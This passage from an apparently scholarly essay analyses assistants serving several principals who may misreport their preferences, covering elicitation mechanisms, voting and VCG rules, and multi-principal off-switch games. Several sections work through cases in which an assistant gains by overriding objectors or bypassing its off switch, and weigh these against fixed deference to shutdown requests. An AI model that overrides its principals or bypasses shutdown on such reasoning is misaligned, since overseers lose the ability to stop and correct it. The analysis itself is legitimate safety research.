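If both people pick honestly, the assistant sees one of them choose the first option and the other choose the third. It would see the same choices if their utilities were (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). The totals would then be 1, 0 and 1, making the middle option the worst instead of the best. No method of inference can distinguish these cases using only each person's favourite option.

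Fickinger and colleagues prove that this problem doesn't go away with time. A single principal who always picks their favourite option shows the assistant everything it needs. But with several principals and some utilities, an assistant that watches first and then commits to one option loses welfare in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example, it loses 0.2 per round.

The assistant therefore needs to know more than each person's favourite option, and the researchers propose an algorithm that elicits each person's whole ranking. M is the number of options.

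1. In each round, every person picks an option. If they haven't picked it before, the robot carries it out and they get the reward.
2. The robot adds 1/*t* to the option's score, where *t* is the number of the round. A first choice earns 1 point, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3.
3. After each round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and chooses one of the M options at random.
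4. If it gets through all M rounds, it chooses an option with probability proportional to the scores.

The probability of getting through all the rounds is exactly one half. People pick their best options first because they would rather have a reward now than later, and because the robot might stop.

The final lottery gives them no reason to do otherwise. If everyone completes their list, it is equivalent to drawing a person at random and then drawing one of their choices, with the first choice twice as likely as the second and three times as likely as the third. This is one of Gibbard's lotteries over unilateral rules, so it would be strategyproof even if the picks required no sacrifice.

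As published, though, the algorithm has a loophole. Someone who picks their favourite repeatedly adds no points after the first pick, so their other choices don't reduce the favourite's chance of being chosen. With two people and three options, this raises the favourite's probability in the lottery from 4/11 to 8/17 if the other person ranks it last. A person who cares only about their favourite loses nothing by doing this. The robot could close the loophole by requiring a new option every round.

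Fickinger and colleagues prove that the algorithm's distortion is at most of order √(M log M). For 100 options that is about 21, ignoring a constant factor, compared with 100 for a random choice. (This is better than the limit of order *m*^(−2/3) mentioned earlier for rankings because that limit applies when everyone's values run from 0 to 1. Here they add up to 1.)

The guarantee means little for three options. In the compromise example, the two extreme options each score 4/3 and the middle one scores 1, so the lottery gives each extreme a higher chance than the middle. The algorithm achieves an average total of 0.661, compared with 0.667 for choosing at random without asking anyone and 0.8 for the best option. Distortion also measures only the final choice, and if the algorithm runs to the end, everyone will already have experienced every option, including those they hate.

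### When some lying is useful

Fickinger and colleagues relate their idea to research in economics and computer science on the cost of lying, where a person of one type can pass as another type at some cost. Such costs can help a designer who wants honest reports, but they can also make the *revelation principle* fail. This principle, a basic tool for designers, holds that whatever a mechanism can achieve, some mechanism under which people are honest can achieve too.

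Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives the example of Beth, who inspects a crate of produce that Pam wants to sell. The crate may be fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants to buy it unless it is rotten. A sale is worth 20 to Pam, who can use dyes and scents to improve the crate's appearance:

- Making decent produce look fresh costs 10.
- Making rotten produce look decent costs 10.
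- Making rotten produce look fresh costs 30.

If Beth accepts whatever looks at least decent, Pam will spend 10 to sell her a rotten crate. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, Pam will dye a decent crate but won't spend the 30 it would take to make a rotten one look fresh. Beth then always makes the right decision, but only because Pam disguises the decent crates. Beth does worse under any rule that keeps Pam honest.

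Kephart also works out the exact condition for the principle to hold. Without payments, whenever type *b* can pass as *x*, type *a* must give up at least as much to pass as *b* as to pass as *x*. Demonstrations usually violate this condition. For example, a gardener who wants 30 minutes on the vegetables gives up less by faking a wish for 40 than by faking a wish for 50, and one who wants 40 can fake 50.

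An assistant could therefore do what Beth does and treat a wish for vegetables as strong only if someone spends 50 minutes on them, knowing that people who want 40 will make the effort and people who want 30 won't. But the designer needs to know roughly how much effort or money each lie takes, and finding a suitable rule can be hard. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) proves that deciding whether any rule achieves a given goal is NP-complete in many versions of the problem, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

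### Stakes that are too small or too unequal

People who share an assistant won't all have the same β, so learning from demonstrations that have consequences for the person giving them shifts influence to whoever has the least to lose by lying. Suppose the gardener who wants 40 minutes lives off the vegetables and demonstrates honestly, while the one who wants 20 demonstrates on a test bed they don't care about. The second gardener can show 0 minutes on the vegetables, and the robot's average is then the 20 minutes that gardener wanted.

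An even bigger problem is that people usually want an assistant to do far more work than they did to teach it. In the restaurant example, more than ten turns each were enough to protect one choice by the assistant. If the assistant then chooses a restaurant every week for a year, a successful lie is worth 52 times as much, so each person would need more than 520 turns first.

Research on repeated auctions faces the same obstacle. A seller repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer and tries to learn from each purchase or refusal how much the buyer values it. A buyer who refuses a good price loses something, just as a person who gives a false demonstration does. Yet *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) proves that the seller can't profit from what it learns if the buyer cares about future rounds as much as the present one. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020),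 a survey, describes a method in which the seller starts with random prices, so that the buyer loses something by most lies, and uses the answers only afterwards. This method works when the buyer is much more impatient than the seller.

People do distort real work for the sake of later rewards. In one form of this, which economists call the *ratchet effect*, workers on performance pay hold back because they expect the firm to respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. They give up money now to protect their future terms. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in experiments, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, also found strong evidence that people restrict their output in a task that required real effort.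 Members of a household can't easily switch to a competing assistant, so their situation is probably closer to the case without competition.

A guilty conscience may deter lying, but training a machine seems to weaken it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they chose example data to train a machine to report for them, only about half chose the honest examples. When they set a dial between accuracy and profit, about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The study doesn't test the collegial mechanism, because these people lost nothing by choosing false examples and weren't competing with other users. It does suggest a designer shouldn't rely on conscience to replace material costs.

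A message can also harm its sender's reputation. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have avoided its problem if it had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones, because racist messages would have harmed their senders more. That is plausible, but the harm depends on how a message looks to others, not on whether it is sincere, so employees who dislike their manager's favourite plan would also keep quiet.

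Since 2020, most work on assistance games has again assumed a single human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, all belonging to one person. Yang and colleagues cite the first paper by Fickinger and colleagues as an example of serving several principals, but leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. Nobody seems to have tested a collegial mechanism on real people with conflicting wishes.

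### A price for pressing the switch

People have difficulty showing through work that they want a robot shut down. They can mow a lawn to show the robot how they want it done, but if they leave it unmown, they may want the robot to stop or may just be tired. So the designer would have to attach a cost to the shutdown request itself.

The assistant can stay off for a while after a press, so that the principal who pressed loses service. This works well for the light sleeper, who loses nothing when the cleaning robot stays off. It works less well against Ben, who gets 3 each weekend from plan *a* and would get 5 from plan *b*. Suppose 50 weekends remain, and the assistant responds to his press by staying off for *L* weekends and then switching to *b*. Ben gets 5 × (50 − *L*) if he presses and 3 × 50 = 150 if he doesn't. To deter him, the assistant has to stay off for more than 20 weekends, and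 Anna, who did nothing wrong, loses 5 on each of them.

What stays off also matters. If only the stopped plan stays off, Ben gets exactly what he wanted. If the whole assistant stays off, the light sleeper may lose their shopping orders and medication reminders for making an honest complaint about the cleaning.

The designer could require people to spend time instead, for instance by holding the button down for several minutes or filling in a form. A sincere press takes as long as a false one, so this requirement can only separate people by how much they have at stake. If the choice comes up only once, having to spend time worth slightly more than 2 would deter Ben from pressing to get *b* instead of *a*. The light sleeper would still spend that time to avoid a loss of 6, but someone with an honest objection worth 1 would put up with the plan. Unlike a money payment, the lost time benefits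 nobody.

Any delay before the assistant stops is also dangerous in an emergency. It would be safer to let a press take effect immediately without penalty and to penalize restarting instead, for example by making the person who pressed wait a day before the assistant offers another plan. Ben would then have to wait for the different plan he wanted, but so would someone who had stopped a harmful plan and urgently needed another.

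## What incentive compatibility costs in deference

Deference means that an assistant waits for its principals' reports and acts on them instead of on its own estimate. Most protections against lying work by ignoring part of what people report, which leaves the assistant with less to gain by waiting. For the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the gain from deferring as

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

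U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human lets it proceed, and E is the average over everything the assistant considers possible. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the assistant's best choice alone, which is to act if the average value is positive and otherwise switch itself off.

With several principals, U becomes the sum u₁ + … + uₙ, and the probability that the action goes ahead depends on their reports, r = (r₁, …, rₙ):

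Δ = E[π(r) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If the reports carry no information about U, then π(r) and U are independent, and the first term splits into E[π(r)] · E[U]. Because π(r) is a probability, its mean lies between 0 and 1, so the product is at most E[U] if E[U] is positive and at most 0 otherwise. Either way Δ is at most 0, and the assistant does at least as well by trusting its own estimate.

People who exaggerate still reveal which side they are on, so lies seldom destroy all the information. The more unsure an assistant is to begin with, the more false answers it can tolerate before asking stops being worthwhile. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking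 is worth 18, a gain of 8. If the range is −10 to 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

Neth points out that asking can stop being worthwhile if the assistant might misread the answer. Suppose the assistant reads a share ε of all answers as their opposite. Asking is then worth 18 − 26ε to the unsure assistant and 40.5 − 41ε to the confident one. The unsure assistant should stop asking when about 31 per cent of answers are misread, and the confident one at 1.2 per cent. A false answer does the same damage as a misread one, so a confident assistant has the least reason to ask people who might lie.

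(Neth also argues that some assistants might not want the information at all. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and so may an agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.)

### Two principals and one action

In this example with invented numbers, two principals share an assistant that is considering a single action. Each principal independently values the action at +3 with probability 1/2, −1 with probability 1/4 and −8 with probability 1/4.

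| Values | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 1/4 | 6 |
| +3 and −1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| +3 and −8 | 1/4 | −5 |
| Both negative | 1/4 | −2, −9 or −16 |

The average value is −0.75 per person, or −1.5 in total. An assistant that doesn't ask therefore switches itself off and gets 0, so Δ equals the value of asking.

If both principals report their values honestly, the assistant acts in the first two rows, and asking is worth 6/4 + 2/4 = 2.0. But a principal at −1 whose partner is at +3 does better to claim −8, because the assistant then stops and the principal avoids a loss of 1. If everyone at −1 does this, the assistant receives only reports of +3 and −8 and stops whenever anyone objects. Asking is then worth 1.5, the same as a vote in which one objection stops the assistant.

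The next table compares the rules. The last two columns show how much each principal gets on average.

| Rule | Total | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the values, everyone honest | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One objection stops the action | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The first principal decides | 1.125 | 1.5 | −0.375 |
| Stop only if both object | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| VCG, before payments | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
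| VCG, if the money leaves the group | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All the rules except the first are strategyproof, and each of the three without payments gives up something different:

- If one objection is enough, the assistant can't tell a mild objection from a severe one. It gives up the actions worth 2, which come up a quarter of the time.
- If the first principal decides, the assistant learns nothing about the second, who would be better off if it had switched itself off without asking anyone.
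- If both have to object, the assistant again ignores how strongly they feel, but this time it goes ahead too often. In a quarter of cases it carries out an action worth −5.

The vote with a single objection keeps three quarters of the achievable value, so the 1/*k* bound is a poor guide to how much value a good rule loses on a decision like this one.

With VCG payments, the assistant makes the right decision every time, but the principals have to pay money. A principal at +3 pays 1 if the other is at −1, and a principal at −8 pays 3 if the other is at +3. Each case comes up a quarter of the time, so the payments average 1.0 and leave the two principals with 1.0, less than they get from the vote.

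Drexl and Kleiner (2018), in *Why Voting?*, prove a general result of this kind for a group that accepts or rejects a proposal. They consider strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike, need no outside money and give nobody a reason to stay away. If payments to outsiders count as a loss and the distribution of values is what they call regular, the best such rule is a vote with a fixed threshold and no payments.

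Refunding the payments can't work, for the same reason as in the household with the robot. Whatever the second principal reports, the first may give a report under which nobody pays, so any refund to the first would sometimes require outside money. Drexl and Kleiner show that the same argument applies to every rule that meets their conditions.

Their theorem assumes that people may have any value within a range. If the assistant knows that only +3, −1 and −8 are possible, it can charge much less than VCG does. It needs to charge only 1, and only to a person who stops the action by reporting −8 against a +3. Someone at −1 then loses 1 either way, from the action if they report truthfully or from the charge if they lie. These charges average 0.25 and leave 1.75, which is more than the vote leaves. But if a value of −2 were also possible, a person at −2 would accept a charge of 1 to stop an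 action worth 3 to the other person, so the assistant would have to charge more.

A weaker honesty requirement removes the loss entirely. Drexl and Kleiner note that the expected-externality mechanism reaches the best outcome with a balanced budget. In this example, each person would pay the other 0.25 for reporting +3, 1.50 for reporting −8 and nothing for reporting −1. The two would keep the full 2.0 between them, as long as each expects the other to be honest and knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values.

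Drexl and Kleiner (2014), in *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making*, find that when the same two people make repeated decisions without payments, simple voting is often still the best rule, however patient they are. This seems to conflict with Casella's proof that two voters gain from storable votes on average. Presumably the two results allow different rules or different preferences.

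### Self-interest as a kind of error

From the assistant's side, a principal who stops an action that is good for the group has made a mistake, even if the press was perfectly sensible for that person. Work on irrational humans therefore applies to selfish ones too. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, study a human who picks the better option with some probability and the worse one otherwise. They argue that the assistant needs only five numbers to decide whether to wait:

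- *P*, the probability that the action is good
- *G*, the average value of a good action
- *L*, the average value of a bad action, which is negative
- *a*, the probability that the human allows a good action
- *b*, the probability that the human allows a bad one

Waiting is then worth

*P* · *a* · *G* + (1 − *P*) · *b* · *L*.

(The theorem as printed has 1 − *b* in place of *b*, but the proof has it right.)

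The total is positive half the time, so *P* = 1/2, and the averages are *G* = 4 and *L* = −7. Under the rule that lets the first principal decide, that principal allows three quarters of the good actions and one quarter of the bad ones. The formula gives 1.5 − 0.875 = 0.625, but the true figure is 1.125.

The formula goes wrong because it assumes that mistakes are equally likely whether the stakes are large or small. In the example, the good actions that the first principal wrongly stops all have a total of 2, while the average good action has a total of 4. The bad actions it wrongly allows all have a total of −5, while the average bad action has a total of −7. So five numbers are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the size of the total. Adding up the mistakes one by one is safer. The first principal forgoes 2 in an eighth of cases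 and causes a loss of 5 in another eighth, so the average total is 2.0 − 0.25 − 0.625 = 1.125.

Benavoli and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to model an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise their own utility, as Wängberg and colleagues in effect do. That criticism is fair if the person is merely confused, but the model fits a conflict of interest quite well. Someone who gains from an action that harms the group deliberately chooses the option that is worse for the group.

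Selfish errors also respond differently to the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a careless human who allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic the person is. With β = 1, this person allows an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1 per cent of the time. The first principal in the example allows an action worth −5 every time it brings them +3. Multiplying everybody's values by ten would make the careless person nearly perfect and wouldn't change the selfish person's decision at all. An assistant can therefore expect careless people to get important decisions right, but it can't expect that of selfish ones.

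If the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains because people's decisions respond to U. The second is what it would lose if they overruled it at random.

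An assistant serving a group has to base its decisions on the total of the members' values. Suppose the values of *n* people are independent and normally distributed around 0 with the same spread. If one person decides for everybody, the assistant achieves only 1/√*n* of what it would with honest reports from everyone, which is 71 per cent with two people and 32 per cent with ten. A majority vote keeps about 80 per cent in a large group. Conflict therefore weakens the case for obeying one person much more than the case for obeying a vote, at least when nobody's feelings are extreme.

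### What private information adds

The argument for waiting also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption but keeps a single human who is perfectly rational and has the same payoff as the assistant. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

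| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user must decide without knowing the type of code. The average is −1 on version 1.0, so the user says no, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user says yes. Always waiting is therefore worth 1.

Under the best strategy, the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The user still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Both are better off when the assistant bypasses the user on legacy code, even though the user is rational and shares its interests.

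Giving the user more information doesn't always make the assistant wait more. In a variant, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two types:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. The user then allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, which gives an average of 1. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A at once and wait only with type B. The user then stops type B on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two versions, which raises the average to 4/3.

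This happens because the user also learns something when the assistant waits. A user who knows the assistant's strategy can infer from being asked that the code is type B, and on version 1.1 this makes a doubtful decision easy. The paper also shows that giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can make it wait less. The results are more intuitive at the extremes. If the user knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can pass all of it on, the assistant can always wait without losing anything. If the assistant knows everything the user knows, it never needs to wait.

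Full communication would solve the file problem. If the assistant told the user the type of code, the user would run it only on the matching version, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The user could equally well tell the assistant the version number, but this works only if the user is honest, which the shared payoff guarantees. Suppose the computer belongs to two people and the one who answers secretly wants to keep the files. This person would say no every time, so waiting would be worth 0. An assistant that ignored the answer and ran whatever code it had would get 0.5.

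Several principals have private information of this kind even if they all know the facts about the code, because each knows only their own value and none knows the total. The assistant can share what it knows with everyone, but it can't make them reveal their values.

### Deference that depends on trust

An assistant that expects some lies can adjust how much it defers. After each set of reports, it works out the average total across all the cases, including those with lies, that would have produced those reports, and acts if that average is positive. If it understands how people lie, asking can't make its decisions worse on average, because it can ignore the reports.

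Thorstad gives a reason to expect such an assistant to stop when it matters. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting off the street, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an AI agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Thorstad adds that the evidence is stronger if people can express how worried they are. That is plausible with one principal, but when there are several, they have reason to exaggerate their worry.

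In the example with two principals, this assistant stops when either of them objects. A lone objection is equally likely to come from someone at −1 or someone at −8, so the average total from going ahead is (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5. But suppose mild objections are more common, with probability 0.4 for −1 and 0.1 for −8. The average total after a lone objection is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = +0.6, so the assistant should go ahead. Across all cases, a policy of overriding lone objectors now has an expected total of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for a policy of stopping.

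The difference grows with the size of the group. If ten people with these values share the assistant and any of them can stop it, all ten approve only once in 1,024 cases. Waiting is then worth about 0.03, while acting without asking is worth 3. An assistant that could bypass the switch would have a strong reason to do so.

This policy does the most harm to the people at −8, who are one in five of the lone objectors. Each of them loses 8 when the assistant overrides them, even though they told the truth. The liars at −1 lose only 1, so their lying hurts the people at −8 more than it hurts them.

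The policy also depends on the assistant being right about its principals. If it believes that objections are mostly mild when in fact half of them are severe, it overrides lone objectors and gets 0.75 instead of 1.5. The opposite mistake, stopping for objections that are mostly mild, loses only 0.3. With these numbers, the assistant should override a lone objector only if it is more than 71 per cent sure that most objections are mild.

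### Deference fixed in advance

A designer can instead decide in advance that the assistant will stop when asked. Nayebi does this by ranking waiting above everything else, which works whatever the assistant and the human each know. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar design by different reasoning. They argue that an order to shut down should have *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it.

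The strongest argument for a fixed rule is that an off switch is most useful when the assistant's estimates are wrong. An assistant that obeys only requests it finds credible uses those same estimates to decide whether to obey. If it has wrongly concluded that its principals are liars, pressing the switch may not correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn more generally that an assistant too sure of its estimates will be hard to correct.

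A fixed rule still has to specify whose request counts. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the system prompt, written by the company running the service, could have strict priority over users' instructions. When principals' wishes conflict, this resembles letting the first principal decide, which left the second worse off than with no assistant. Obeying a press from either principal treats the two alike and is worth 1.5 in the original example.

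Under the veto, the people who wanted the action lose out. If the action is worth +3 to one principal and −1 to the other, blocking it deprives the first of a gain of 3 and spares the second a loss of 1. Nobody suffers a loss of 8, but the group misses many actions that would have benefited it.

How much a fixed rule loses also depends on what else the assistant is allowed to do. In the file example, an assistant that always waits gets 1 instead of 7/4 if it can't tell the user anything. If it can describe the code truthfully, as Nayebi's assistant can, it gets 2 by always waiting and loses nothing. Users' ignorance is therefore a weak reason to bypass them when the assistant could inform them, although telling them everything would not remove a conflict of interest.

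Some ways of making an assistant accept shutdown lower its performance more. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and illustrates it with agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. In his example, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets more coins. The trained agent chooses at random between the short and long runs, however many coins the long one offers. The loss affects all its users, even if none of them ever lies.

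Another option is to make the assistant more uncertain about people's wishes than the evidence warrants, so that it has more reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a human who gives the assistant a noisy hint about their preferences. The extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait, but the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from a mismatch was greater when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

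The two approaches suit different decisions. A fixed rule seems better for shutdown requests, since ignoring a sincere one can do far more harm than obeying a false one. When a group is choosing a restaurant, the assistant can reasonably give less weight to someone who claims every week that the alternative is unbearable.

Designers can also use what they know about lying without letting the assistant judge individual people. They can study how severe objections usually are in groups of a given kind, then fix the number of objections needed to stop an action. That number is one in the original example, and would be two if mild objections were more common. A threshold fixed this way keeps the vote strategyproof. A person at −8 in a group with a threshold of two can still lose 8, but knows about that risk before agreeing to share the assistant.

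*Trustworthy Agentic AI* mentions systems that bring conflicts between principals into the open so that somebody with more authority can resolve them. Two equals who share an assistant have nobody above them, but they could negotiate after an objection. A person who values the action at +3 could pay the objector 2 to withdraw the objection. An objector at −1 would accept, and one at −8 would refuse. This would recover the actions worth 2 in total that the veto loses, but it would also give a person who likes the action a reason to object and wait for an offer.
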